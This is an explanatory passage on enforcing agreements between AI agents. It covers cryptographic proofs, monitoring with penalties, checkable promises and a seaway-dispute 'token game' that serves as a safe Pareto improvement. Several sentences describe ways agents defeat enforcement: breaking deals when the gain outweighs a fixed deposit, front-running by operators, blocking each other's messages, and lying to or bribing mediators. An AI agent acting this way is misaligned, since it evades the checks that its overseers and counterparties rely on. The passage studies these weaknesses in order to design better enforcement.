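All these experiments rely on a program that carries out the agreement. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to replace it outside a simulation. One is to use cryptography to prove that an agent or a commitment device has run the agreed program correctly. In 2023, such proofs were possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but they made the network take 10 to 20 times longer to run. The other, which most real systems used, is to monitor agents and penalize those that break their commitments.

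An agent can still break an agreement if it is willing to pay the penalty. Fines also have to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if observers detect only a quarter of breaches, the fine must exceed four units instead of one. A fixed deposit works even less well when the stakes vary. If an agent deposits 5, and breaking an agreement usually gains it 1 but occasionally 50, it will keep the minor agreements and break the most important ones (own calculation). Sun and colleagues mention a loss of $20 million after someone exploited such an imbalance.

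The operator of the device may also exploit its position. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, the operator that assembles the next batch of transactions sees them before they take effect. It can place its own transactions just before or after someone else's and profit at that person's expense. In a Markov commitment game, a dishonest operator could show one shop its rival's proposed price before the shop makes its own proposal. The shop could then undercut that price while making sure its rival would still consent (own calculation). Agents can prevent this by submitting encrypted proposals and revealing them together.

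Sun and colleagues also warn that agents may block each other's messages. If a missing answer counts as a refusal, this attack is especially effective against agreements that need unanimous consent, because blocking one agent's answer prevents the whole agreement (own calculation). Agents may also give mediators false information or bribe them.

### Promises that outsiders can check

A court can enforce a promise only if it can tell whether someone has broken it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that an observer can check after the game. They consider this property close to necessary for any outside enforcement. An observer can check agreements in a Markov commitment game whenever the agents' actions are visible, because each agent has promised a definite action. An observer can also check a promise to act at random if the parties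 make the random draw in public.

Programs that read each other's code are harder to check. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* relies on agents reading each other's code, so each agent needs proof that the code it has read is the code the other will run. Sun and colleagues point out that agents may want to keep their parameters secret for commercial or privacy reasons. Such agents might ask an intermediary to vouch for them, but the intermediary could accept a bribe to lie.

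Checkable commitments can also help parties who can't agree on who should get what. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries that dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or with its navy. Claiming only the disputed part is always better for a country, whatever the other does, which leaves this game:

| | B announces | B sends its navy |
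|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get about 5, they can't agree on an outcome, because no combination of actions gives them more than 7 in total. They can instead agree to play a "token game", in which each secretly writes down "announce" or "navy". The two answers determine a lottery over real actions, which both countries must then carry out. They choose the lotteries so that the average payoffs are 0.6 times the original ones plus 2:

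| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **A writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even lottery between both announcing and both sending their navies (own calculation). The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, so the countries will presumably make the same choices in it. Whatever they choose, neither country does worse on average than in the original game, and at least one does better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The countries don't need to agree on who will win or predict how the dispute would have ended.

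A Markov commitment game doesn't allow this agreement, because its agents can't commit to lotteries. The agreement also needs strong enforcement. To give A 5 and B 2 on average, the lottery has A claim the whole seaway with its navy and B claim it by announcement two thirds of the time. In that outcome, A gets 8 and B gets −1. B could get 10 instead by claiming only the disputed part, so a court would need a penalty worth more than 11 to B to make B comply (own calculation).
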